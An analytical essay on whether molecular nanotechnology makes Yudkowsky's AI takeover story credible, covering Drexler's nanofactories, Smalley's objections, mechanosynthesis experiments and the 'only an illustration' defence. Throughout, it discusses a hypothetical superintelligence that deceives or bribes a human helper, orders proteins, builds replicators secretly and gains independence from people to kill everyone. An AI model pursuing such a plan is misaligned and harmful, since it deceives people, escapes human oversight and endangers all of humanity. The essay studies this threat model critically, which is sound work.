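# Nanotechnology in arguments for AI takeover: the feasibility objection and the reply that it is only an illustration

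## The takeover story and the work it does in the argument

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which machines build products, including copies of themselves, with every atom in a planned place. Nobody has built such machines. They matter to arguments about AI because Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used them for some twenty years to illustrate how a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) could defeat humanity. In his story, the AI invents the machines, they multiply, and humanity loses before anyone understands what is happening. Sceptics doubt that chemistry allows such machines. The chemist Richard Smalley raised the best-known objections between 2001 and 2003, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the blogger titotal, later checked the story against laboratory work.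 Defenders answer that nanotechnology is only an example, or a "lower bound" on what a superintelligence could do. Critics then ask whether a takeover by other means would be as fast or as hard to resist.

### Drexler's machines

The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s. Other people soon applied the word to many kinds of small-scale work, including the particles that block ultraviolet light in sunscreen, and Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an article in a chemists' magazine, introduced an exchange of letters with Smalley in which Drexler set out his terms. He used "assembler" to mean a proposed molecular device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision.

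An assembler would use mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds reactive molecules in position and presses them together at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and the chemist picks conditions under which enough of the collisions give the right product. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group around the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the mechanosynthesis cycle in its introduction *What is a Nanofactory?* A tool approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, then withdraws and recharges. Thousands of repetitions would build up a part. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare ordinary reactions to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping that some stick. They compare a living cell making proteins to a child joining ready-made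 LEGO sets by hand, and mechanosynthesis to placing single bricks.

One assembler would make very little, so Drexler proposed the nanofactory, a system of many assemblers with conveyors and computers that would join small parts into larger ones until they formed a product of ordinary size. He argued that it would be highly productive because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery can produce a million times as much.

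*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, predicts that a nanofactory weighing a kilogram or more would make its own weight in products within hours, from simple molecules. It cites a preliminary estimate of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, comparable with the energy needed to refine aluminium. Because the factory could also make solar collectors and plants to process its raw materials, present-day industry would not limit its output. Doubling the factory and everything that supports it might take as little as a few days, though the book calls this figure speculative because there are no detailed designs. If doubling took three days, one kilogram of factory would become about a million tonnes in ninety days, provided energy and raw materials kept pace.

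Chemists and nanotechnology advocates use the word "diamondoid" for different things. To a chemist, a diamondoid is a molecule, a rigid cage of carbon and hydrogen whose framework resembles a fragment of the diamond crystal. The smallest is adamantane, which *Elucidating the Structures of Substituted Adamantyl Esters and Ethers Using Rotational Spectroscopy* (2025) describes as ten carbon and sixteen hydrogen atoms in three fused rings. These molecules occur in petroleum, and chemists first isolated them from it in 1933, according to *The Adamantaneland Revisited* (2025). Advocates of nanotechnology use the word for a whole class of building materials. The Nanofactory Collaboration includes diamond itself and any stiff solid with a similarly dense network of bonds, such as silicon carbide, sapphire or carbon nanotubes. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" are imaginary machines about the size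 of bacteria, and they are diamondoid in the advocates' sense. The fact that chemists can buy adamantane is therefore no evidence that anyone can build such a machine.

### The story in 2022 and in 2008

The version now in dispute comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 post "AGI Ruin", and titotal discusses it in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. In it, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make biological molecules to order, and the firm ships back proteins. A human whom the AI has bribed or persuaded, and who doesn't know an AI is involved, mixes them. The proteins form a crude first-stage nanofactory, which builds the more advanced machinery that makes the diamondoid bacteria. The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies unnoticed, and kill everyone at almost the same moment.

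These free-floating replicators don't fit well with the technology as Drexler later described it. In the 2003 letters he insisted that a nanofactory contains no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". According to the nanotechnology chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, his early fear of runaway replicators was based on an obsolete design. The chapter allows only that someone might release such replicators on purpose, and adds that non-replicating weapons would work better for most purposes. The 2022 story combines two different machines, using a nanofactory to make the older kind of roaming replicator. An argument that a nanofactory could work therefore doesn't show that the diamondoid bacteria could.

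An earlier version appeared in a chapter on AI and global risk, which Yudkowsky announced in draft in June 2006 and published in the same Oxford volume (Yudkowsky 2008). He wrote the passage to answer the objection that a merely fast AI is no great threat because it can act only as fast as human hands carry out its orders. Yudkowsky replied that physics allows a brain to run a million times faster than a human one, fast enough to do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He added that physics does not limit action to the speed of hands either, since molecules react in far less than a billionth of a second and Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform over a million operations per second. He asked the reader to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all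 their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms.

Yudkowsky then sketched one such path. The AI learns to design proteins that do chosen jobs, orders them from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to combine them. The result is a primitive system that works in water and takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound. The AI uses it to build a better system, then uses that one to build the next, until it reaches molecular nanotechnology. He imagined that this might take about a week from the day the AI could solve the protein folding problem, and he stressed that the scenario was only something he had thought of.

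Much of the route in the takeover story comes from Drexler. The last chapter of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) lays out stages that lead from soft machines in solution to diamondoid machines in an inert environment, with sound among the means of power and control. The story's one-week timescale does not come from him. In 2003 he still called molecular manufacturing a "multistage systems engineering effort" and said that uncoordinated science projects would never achieve it.

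Yudkowsky considered a week a long time because a mind running at a million times human speed would fit more than 19,000 years of thinking into it, but a week is very short for the physical steps. The fastest laboratories he mentioned advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so seven days allow one order, perhaps two, and every later generation of machinery has to be built in the time left. The AI could keep to this timetable only if it got nearly everything right by calculation, without the rounds of failure and repair that take up most of the time in a human laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares have since granted, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, that an AI would have to run physical tests. The timetable therefore depends heavily on their guess that the testing need not take long.

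The story's first step has held up better than its timetable. In 2008, protein folding was the obvious part to doubt. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The story requires the reverse and harder task of inventing sequences that will do a given job alongside other molecules. There has been progress on this too, and Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has brought breakthroughs in protein engineering and so opened a path to molecular machinery. But wet protein machines are only an early stage in the story, and the decisive powers all come at the end.

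### Rapid infrastructure

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term "rapid infrastructure" for what the AI is after, a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular nanotechnology fits the description because its basic operations are fast and its parts are atoms, which are ready-made, identical and in enormous supply, so the machinery can copy itself and grow exponentially. He allowed that there might be other ways to get rapid infrastructure. He also compared the AI's method to that of a computer intruder who chains several small weaknesses together to gain full control of a system, and who tries another path whenever one is blocked.

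In this account, once the AI has rapid infrastructure, events move at its pace and humans no longer take part in them. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could rearrange matter to suit its goal, without needing robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. People would die because they are made of matter too.

The same reasoning applies between AIs. Yudkowsky described a close race in which one AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it. Those six hours could be enough for the leader to shut down the rival's research for good. He called this a first-mover effect, meaning that the whole future depends on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold. If a first mover can win outright, he reasoned, people can't rely on many friendly AIs to police a few hostile ones, because a hostile AI may come first, so someone has to make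 the first such AI safe at the first attempt.

### Speed, secrecy and independence

The machines serve three separate purposes in this argument, and critics and defenders often fail to address each other's points because they have different purposes in mind.

Speed is the oldest element of the takeover story. If the nanomachines arrive within a week and double within days, no government can organise a response and no second AI can catch up. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter relies almost entirely on speed. The AI deceives a helper, but Yudkowsky doesn't describe machines that hide until a chosen moment, because an AI that moves so much faster than people has little need to hide from them.

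By 2022 he had added secrecy. The diamondoid bacteria are too small to see, they spread before they do any harm, and they act all at once, so nobody has a chance to fight back. With this secrecy the AI could act more slowly, since a plan that takes two years works just as well if no one notices it during that time. Speed and secrecy can also conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation by Freitas that micron-sized replicators living on sunlight and air could multiply enough to black out the sky in less than three days, which people would notice.

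The AI's need to become independent of people is easier to overlook. An AI depends on chips, buildings and electricity that people make, repair and supply, so one that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. To survive, it would have to keep its power, chips and machines running, and replace them, without human labour. Machines that build more machines out of air and sunlight would solve the whole problem, because they would do the work of the mines, chip plants and power stations and of the millions of people who work in them.

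Each objection in the later sections should therefore be judged by which of these jobs it removes. The complaint that diamond is brittle removes none of them, because advocates use "diamondoid" for many materials and expect real products to resemble composites. Evidence that the machines would take decades of laboratory work to develop is far more serious. It removes speed and probably secrecy, since a research programme that long is hard to conceal, but an AI that completed the programme would still end up independent. If replicators could work only inside a controlled plant, the AI would lose the hidden worldwide strike but keep the nanofactory that replaces human industry. If no compact, general-purpose factory that copies itself is possible, the AI loses its short cut to independence and has to find another way to do without people, or keep them alive and working.

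The story supports a wider claim that Yudkowsky makes in the same point of the 2022 post. He claims that a sufficiently capable mind, given even a modest channel of influence on the world, can gain overwhelming power that does not depend on human infrastructure. In the story, that channel is only some emails and one gullible helper. He tells the story in such concrete detail because a single workable route would be enough to establish the claim.

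As he words it, however, the claim requires only that the AI become independent of people. It sets no time limit and does not require that the AI go unnoticed. An AI that spent thirty years building robot factories in plain view until it no longer needed anyone would satisfy it. Yet the practical conclusion, that people get one attempt at making such an AI safe and no chance to correct a mistake, depends on speed or secrecy, and so far the argument has relied on nanotechnology for both.

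## Can such machines be built? Smalley's objections and the laboratory record

Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of pure carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He gave two reasons, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that both are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to replication as such. They still threaten the whole scheme, because a nanofactory that can't place molecules can't make anything, including a copy of itself.

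### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's fat fingers argument is that a machine can't fit enough manipulators around a chemical reaction to control every atom involved. By his count, between five and fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in an ordinary reaction, in a region no more than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He assumed that a machine could get the right product only by controlling every one of those atoms, and that each atom would need its own manipulator. But manipulators are made of atoms too, so they can't be thinner than an atom, and there isn't room for that many around one reaction.

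Smalley's sticky fingers argument is that a manipulator would often be unable to release an atom in the right spot. It has to bond to the atom to carry it, and the bond remains when the atom reaches its destination. Smalley called both this and the fat fingers problem fundamental.

In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler rejected the assumption that every atom needs a manipulator. He replied that his assemblers would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings up the other. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and senses single atoms through a tiny electric current. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that link amino acids into proteins, also make atomically precise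 products without gripping individual atoms.

This answer shows that the fat fingers objection does not prove such machines impossible. Smalley replied that larger building blocks contain more atoms and so need even more fingers, but this still assumes that fingers must control the individual atoms, which Drexler had denied.

In his last letter, Smalley made a better argument that doesn't depend on fingers. He wrote that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way anyone wants. The atoms have to follow one particular path through a vast number of possible arrangements, and an arm that moves in only a few directions can't steer them along it. Drexler had said that if some conditions give the wrong product, the designer must choose other conditions or another product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable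 choices would be anything but "a very, very short list".

Drexler did not meet that challenge, and he did little more to answer the sticky fingers objection. Freitas and Merkle reply that even if some reactions don't work, a great many others might. That is a fair answer to the claim that the problem is "fundamental", but it doesn't establish which reactions work, or whether there are enough of them to build a machine. Experiments were still needed to find out with which tools and surfaces the cargo stays stuck to the tool, and how often.

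### Water or an unknown chemistry

Drexler had compared his assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make an enormous variety of materials, he noted, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that an assembler that works without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

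Drexler chose the dry option, with no enzymes in his nanofactories. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would replace the solvent and catalyst, and exact positioning would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With suitable reactants, he expected each step to be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. He also pointed out that chemists already make diamond and nanotubes without water, by depositing them from a gas. Dry chemistry was therefore known to work, but nobody had shown that a machine could carry it out repeatedly, one chosen site at a time, with almost no mistakes.

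Outside reviewers did not resolve the dispute. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no scientific consensus, and none of the people interviewed for it called the Drexler–Smalley exchange conclusive. It also describes a US National Academy of Sciences report whose committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. The committee thought that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed of such a system. These unknowns largely match Smalley's list.

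### Two carbon atoms on diamond

A calculation by Freitas, Merkle and their co-workers shows what stickiness means in practice. Freitas included the study in a patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, and titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, has explained it for lay readers. The task, about as small as a construction task can be, is to put one pair of carbon atoms on a clean diamond surface in a vacuum. The tool is a molecule of fused adamantane cages in which two germanium or silicon atoms replace carbon atoms at the corners, and the carbon pair hangs from those two atoms.

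The researchers computed the energy at each stage with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. Breaking one strong chemical bond takes up to about five electronvolts (eV). As the tool comes down, the carbon pair bonds to the diamond while still attached to the tool. This releases about 3 eV, so it happens readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind requires overcoming a barrier of about 5 eV. A machine can supply that much energy by pulling, but pulling does not select which bonds break, and the barrier is about 1 eV lower if the carbon comes away with the tool. titotal compares the process to laying bricks in gloves coated with superglue.

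In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit its cargo in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. The team considered this good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing. They also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool would pull hydrogen off a neighbour, ruining itself, so a factory with many of them would have to keep them apart.

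A later paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), gave a better result. Jingping Peng, Freitas, Merkle and others recomputed the forces from the electrons as the atoms moved, and also tested a tin version of the tool. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool successfully placed its carbon at both room temperature and 80 kelvin (about −193 °C).

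titotal finds it strange that the atoms should end up in the less favourable state every time. It is less strange than it looks. When something pulls on a chain of bonds, the one that breaks is the one that can bear the least force, which need not be the one that takes the least energy to break. Still, two simulations of nearly the same event gave opposite answers, and only an experiment could settle which was right.

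### From diamond to silicon

The only experimental group to join the Nanofactory Collaboration was that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He joined as a critic, having written in 2004 that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck irreversibly to the tip of his microscope.

His group began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months. He told titotal that they had obtained only a few poor images with an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a tip and a surface. Without good images, they could not have checked whether any carbon was in the right place. Much of the difficulty was practical. An experimenter who damages the tip on silicon can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the tip has to be moved to a metal sample for repair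 and then back again. Clean diamond surfaces are also laborious to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1200 °C. The group moved to silicon and did better, using mechanical force to flip a tiny switch on the surface.

Based on this history, titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they were possible at all. Whether a superintelligence could shorten the wait is a separate question. By then, optimists' forecasts had already failed. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle had suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019.

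The laboratory record has since improved. *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024) presents atomic-resolution images of bare and hydrogen-covered diamond, so the obstacle that stopped Moriarty's group is no longer as serious, but nobody built anything on the diamond in that work. The results that bear directly on the sticky fingers objection come from work on silicon by CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

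The company's first step was to reverse the roles of tip and sample in a scanning tunneling microscope. Normally a sharp tip whose exact atomic structure is unknown scans a flat surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) instead scattered tall molecules of known structure over a surface and used a flat silicon chip as the probe. Each molecule first acts as the tip that images the chip, and then reacts with it. With the voltage at zero, so that only the mechanical approach drove the reaction, they removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

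In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then did on silicon what the simulations had attempted on diamond. Their tool is again an adamantane cage with a germanium atom, carrying a pair of carbon atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, pressed the tool against the gap and withdrew it, which left the carbon behind in 184 of 197 attempts. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, which nobody had reported before.

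In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to protect the surrounding surface. The tool deposited its carbon only about half the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. When they replaced the tool's germanium atom with a carbon atom and shortened its legs, it never deposited carbon and always removed a silicon atom.

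| Tool | Surface | Outcome counted | Frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Silicon with hydrogen | Removes one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Germanium | Silicon with hydrogen, site cleared | Leaves a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Germanium | Bare silicon | Leaves a carbon pair | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Carbon | Bare silicon | Removes a silicon atom | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

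Smalley was right that atoms stick to the tool, but if he meant that nothing can be done about it, he was wrong. Preparing the surface raised the same tool's success rate from 54 to 93 per cent, which is the kind of remedy Drexler had in mind when he spoke of choosing different conditions. Simply comparing bond energies is also a poor guide to which bond will break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon is bonded very slightly more strongly to the tool than to the chip (5.200 against 5.139 eV), yet the bond to the tool nearly always breaks first. This makes the favourable simulation of 2006 more believable, though nobody has repeated the experiment on diamond.

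Smalley's remark about the short list of reactions has held up better. These experiments reliably performed only a few: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and lengthening a carbon chain. They took place in an extreme vacuum, most of them at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Cowie and colleagues moved the tool closer in tiny steps, taking a new image after each. Each tool delivers one cargo, and chemists make the tools in bulk by ordinary methods. A nanofactory would have to recharge its tools and, to reach the speed Drexler expected, use them about a million times a second.

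Errors are a further problem because the chance of a flawless result falls with each added step. The four steps that produced two neighbouring four-carbon chains succeeded at rates between 84 and 97 per cent, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of all four succeeding. One of Drexler's designs is a gear of roughly 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 steps, and each step would have to succeed 99.96 per cent of the time to give just a 50 per cent chance of a flawless gear. Repair can lower the required success rate, and Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom that one of their steps had left behind, but a machine would have to detect each mistake before it could repair it.

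Titotal's description of the field as "fairly dead" no longer holds, nor does the complaint that nobody can place two carbon atoms by mechanical force. This is some reason to think that the estimate of 60 years is too long, but the experiments give no basis for a new one. Nobody has yet built a moving part this way, much less a device that makes another device.

### The argument from living cells

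Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason for confidence, which does not depend on laboratory progress. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes read genetic instructions and build whatever protein the instructions specify. Cells are therefore an existence proof, an actual example showing that a kind of thing is possible.

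The example of living cells does answer sweeping objections. According to Freitas and Merkle, early critics claimed that heat or quantum effects would prevent any molecular machine from working, and cells are a counterexample. But an alga is a soft machine full of water, while the machines in the takeover story are stiff and far tougher than living tissue. To argue from algae to these machines, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why nothing like them has ever evolved.

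They attribute this to the limits of natural selection. It works through small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself, so it can't reach a design that needs several new parts at once. Proteins suit this process because the forces that keep them folded are mostly weak, like static cling. A mutation often yields a slightly different protein that still works, whereas a change to a tightly bonded structure would more often yield nothing useful. On this view, living things are made of soft materials because these are easy to evolve, and an engineer would not be bound by the same limit. Ribosomes already make proteins that help to lay down bone and wood, and a clever designer could use such proteins to build smaller, more precise tools out of stronger materials.

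The blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, replies that the absence of diamond bones is due to chemistry and doesn't show that evolution missed something. Calcium phosphate, the mineral in bone, forms from ions that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry. Growing diamond requires fragments so reactive that an enzyme can't keep them stable. The hardest step is attaching a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom that already has three, because the usual ways of joining carbon atoms no longer work. A commenter who had questioned this conceded that it would be very hard with enzymes, but still thought a few routes might exist. bhauth adds that strong materials did evolve where strength was useful. Spider silk can be stronger than steel by volume, and the fibres in wood can be stronger than steel by weight.

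bhauth's further point, that real diamond films break under quite modest loads, has less force. Large pieces of diamond are weak because they contain flaws, and a machine the size of a bacterium, built atom by atom, might contain none. The chemical objection is the serious one, and the Ottawa experiments fit it rather well. Their tools carry exactly the kind of reactive fragment that bhauth describes, and they work because a large steel apparatus keeps air and water away from them.

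Weak bonds also have advantages that the comparison with static cling omits. An enzyme grips its molecules loosely, helps them react, and releases the product, which is how cells avoid the sticky fingers problem. titotal argues that proteins are versatile partly because they combine strong and weak bonds. An organic chemist who checked that argument added that a cell can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while a broken diamondoid part would have to be taken apart atom by atom. A stiff replicator would need other ways to handle molecules and recycle its parts.

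Cells show that wet, soft replicators are possible, but dry, stiff ones remain unproven. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this when they write that physical possibility doesn't prove engineers will succeed. The gap matters more for the diamondoid bacteria than for the nanofactory, which could sit inside a vacuum chamber of any size. A replicator drifting through the air would have to maintain a vacuum inside a shell a thousandth of a millimetre across while taking in raw material, and bhauth doubts that any pump so small could keep up with the leaks. Both designs also depend on getting from proteins to hard machinery. The physicist Richard Jones, whom GiveWell interviewed, was sceptical that anyone could develop hard nanosystems from soft ones.

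### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

When titotal published the history of the diamond work in 2023, Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" because the word made people "panic" about the lack of any known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. He now preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are among the strongest chemical bonds.

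titotal objected that the new term was worse. Covalent bonds are the commonest bonds in organic chemistry, and every ordinary bacterium is full of them. They link the amino acids in each protein chain, and in some proteins they also pin the folded chain together. The phrase therefore fails to distinguish the imagined machines from real bacteria, and it gives a reader who wants to check the claim nothing to search for. Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints: steel beams joined with sticky tape have the strength of the tape. What he has in mind is a machine with strong bonds at the places where a protein has weak ones.

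That is a coherent idea, and titotal accepts that such a machine could be tougher than a cell. But most of the positive evidence that stiff molecular machinery would work comes from the detailed calculations Drexler, Freitas and Merkle did on diamond and similar solids. Someone who adopts the new name because diamond is too hard to build can't keep citing diamond's strength and stiffness, since the new name doesn't specify a material that shares them.

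The material makes a large difference to titotal's estimates. In the discussion under the 2023 post, titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at between 0 and 10 per cent. The estimate was above 95 per cent for a self-replicating machine that could be made of any material and only had to be more impressive than bacteria and viruses, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive it could be.

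## What the "only an illustration" reply claims

Defenders of the takeover story say that nanotechnology is only an example, so they don't have to win the argument about chemistry. In *For FAI* ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI"), a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, a materials scientist complained that nanomachines made worries about AI look like science fiction. The scientist agreed that a superintelligence could take over, but pointed out that AI and nanotechnology together can't be more probable than AI alone, so adding nanotechnology only weakens the forecast. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would have a dozen powerful technologies to choose from, and that nanotechnology was "just one example".

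Yudkowsky has said much the same. In the 2022 post he called nanotechnology the "concrete example I usually use" and the emailed DNA story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful enough intelligence would kill everyone. He chose the example because others had already analysed in some detail what nanotechnology should at least be able to do.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nanotechnology "illustrates" the broader point that a superintelligence with a small lead could probably find some technology for taking over the planet. They think the most likely outcome is that it finds something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They add that this guess "isn't critical" to their book, because humanity would lose even if no technology could bring immediate victory. The takeover scenario in the book does not use atomically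 precise manufacturing.

These passages make two claims. The illustration claim is that the conclusion doesn't depend on this example. A proof that nanotechnology is impossible would remove some support for the conclusion but wouldn't refute it. The lower-bound claim is that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and the same proof would refute it. The 2022 post makes both claims within a few lines, which helps explain why the two sides so often argue about different claims. A critic shows that the machines may not work, which weakens the lower-bound claim, and a defender answers that they were only an example, which defends the illustration claim.

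Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the lower bound to plans that nobody has thought of. They reason that if an AI could build such machines but did something else, the alternative would be "at least that decisive", because the AI would pass over a good option only for a better one. This argument holds only if the AI could in fact build the machines. Even then, the alternative need only be better for the AI's goals. An AI that cared more about certainty than speed might prefer a reliable plan that took ten years.

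### Losing to a stronger chess player

People often explain the illustration claim with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing without foreseeing a single move, and a beginner who could foresee the moves would be as good as the grandmaster. Finding a flaw in one imagined line of attack is therefore no reason to expect to win. Astral Codex Ten (2025), a blog, attributes a bolder version to people who speculate about superintelligence, in which a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

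The analogy is a sound answer to someone who demands the exact plan before worrying at all. But the chess forecast is reliable because it is based on a long record of games. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent on average. Nobody has a comparable record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

In chess, both players also start with equal forces. Skill can make up for some missing pieces, but even a brilliant player can't checkmate with only a king. An AI that depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs is like a player who starts with very few pieces. Whether better thinking can make up for this depends on what is physically possible for the AI, and nanotechnology was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a great deal is possible.

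We also can't use the chess analogy to predict anything except who will win. The beginner doesn't know whether the game will last fifteen moves or sixty, or whether the danger will be obvious by the tenth. The claim that people get only one attempt at making such an AI safe depends on the AI acting quickly or secretly, so it needs evidence beyond the chess analogy.

### Physics, invention and time

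The lower-bound claim has three parts: physics permits the machines, a superintelligence could invent them, and it could do so in time and unnoticed. Drexler's calculations bear only on what physics permits.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler deliberately chose designs that he could analyse, even where better ones probably existed. His computers use sliding diamond rods because in 1992 rods were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* recounts that four years later Drexler and Merkle estimated, using less cautious calculations, that a more advanced design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler's rough sketch of a manipulator arm required millions of atoms, but a later attempt at such a machine needed only 2,596. His figures are cautious estimates of how well the machines would perform if somebody built them.

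How to build them is a separate problem. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a pressure vessel of diamond or sapphire a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells when filled to only 1,000. The calculation does not include a method for making the vessel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect Freitas's exact design to run into some problem, but they argue that engineers need only one design that works.

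Early rocketry shows both the value and the limits of such calculations. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. He was right, but a rocket first reached space 41 years later, and he could not have used his equation to predict how long the engineering would take. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples from among the successes.

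One participant in the 2013 debate, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology between 1997 and 2003, made the same distinction. This commenter thought that Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond anything Drexler had said. The commenter doubted the step in which mail-order proteins form a first working nanosystem, and asked whether Drexler had ever implied that this would succeed without a lot of trial and error.

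The two sides are close on whether superintelligences could eventually invent a general-purpose nanofactory. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posts as "kokotajlod", asked whether a galactic empire of superintelligences could build one within a million years, assuming that physics allows it. He thought the answer was obviously yes, and titotal agreed that it was almost certain. They disagree about how much can happen on one planet in a few years.

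### Thinking and testing

titotal expects physical work to set the pace. Researchers can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for systems of useful size, so they use approximations, which also become very expensive as the number of atoms grows. A good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. An AI that used human laboratories would have to work at human pace. If it wanted to avoid that, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. titotal thought that humanity would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attempt if anyone bothered to look.

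Kokotajlo replied that the right measure was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not the pace of human science. He argued that they would have plenty of ingenuity, so the limit would be either experiments or computing power. Estimates of how much of either the problem requires could be off by many powers of ten, he said, but a million superintelligences could supply far more than humanity has so far. Humans in the laboratory would serve as the AIs' hands, and a specialised automated laboratory might take a year or two to build. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like device at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5 per cent. He admitted that these numbers were wild guesses and said that titotal's seemed no better founded.

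Yudkowsky later wrote that he "broadly" endorsed Kokotajlo's reply, but the reply supports a much weaker claim than the takeover story requires. Kokotajlo was imagining an obedient nation of human helpers. He said he had not assumed secrecy, which would probably make the work significantly harder. titotal answered that somebody in such a nation would warn the outside world, and that AIs with enough control to prevent that warning would hardly need nanotechnology. A 50% chance of success after several years of work by a whole country is a serious danger, but in the takeover story the AI succeeds within a week, using one gullible helper and a beaker.

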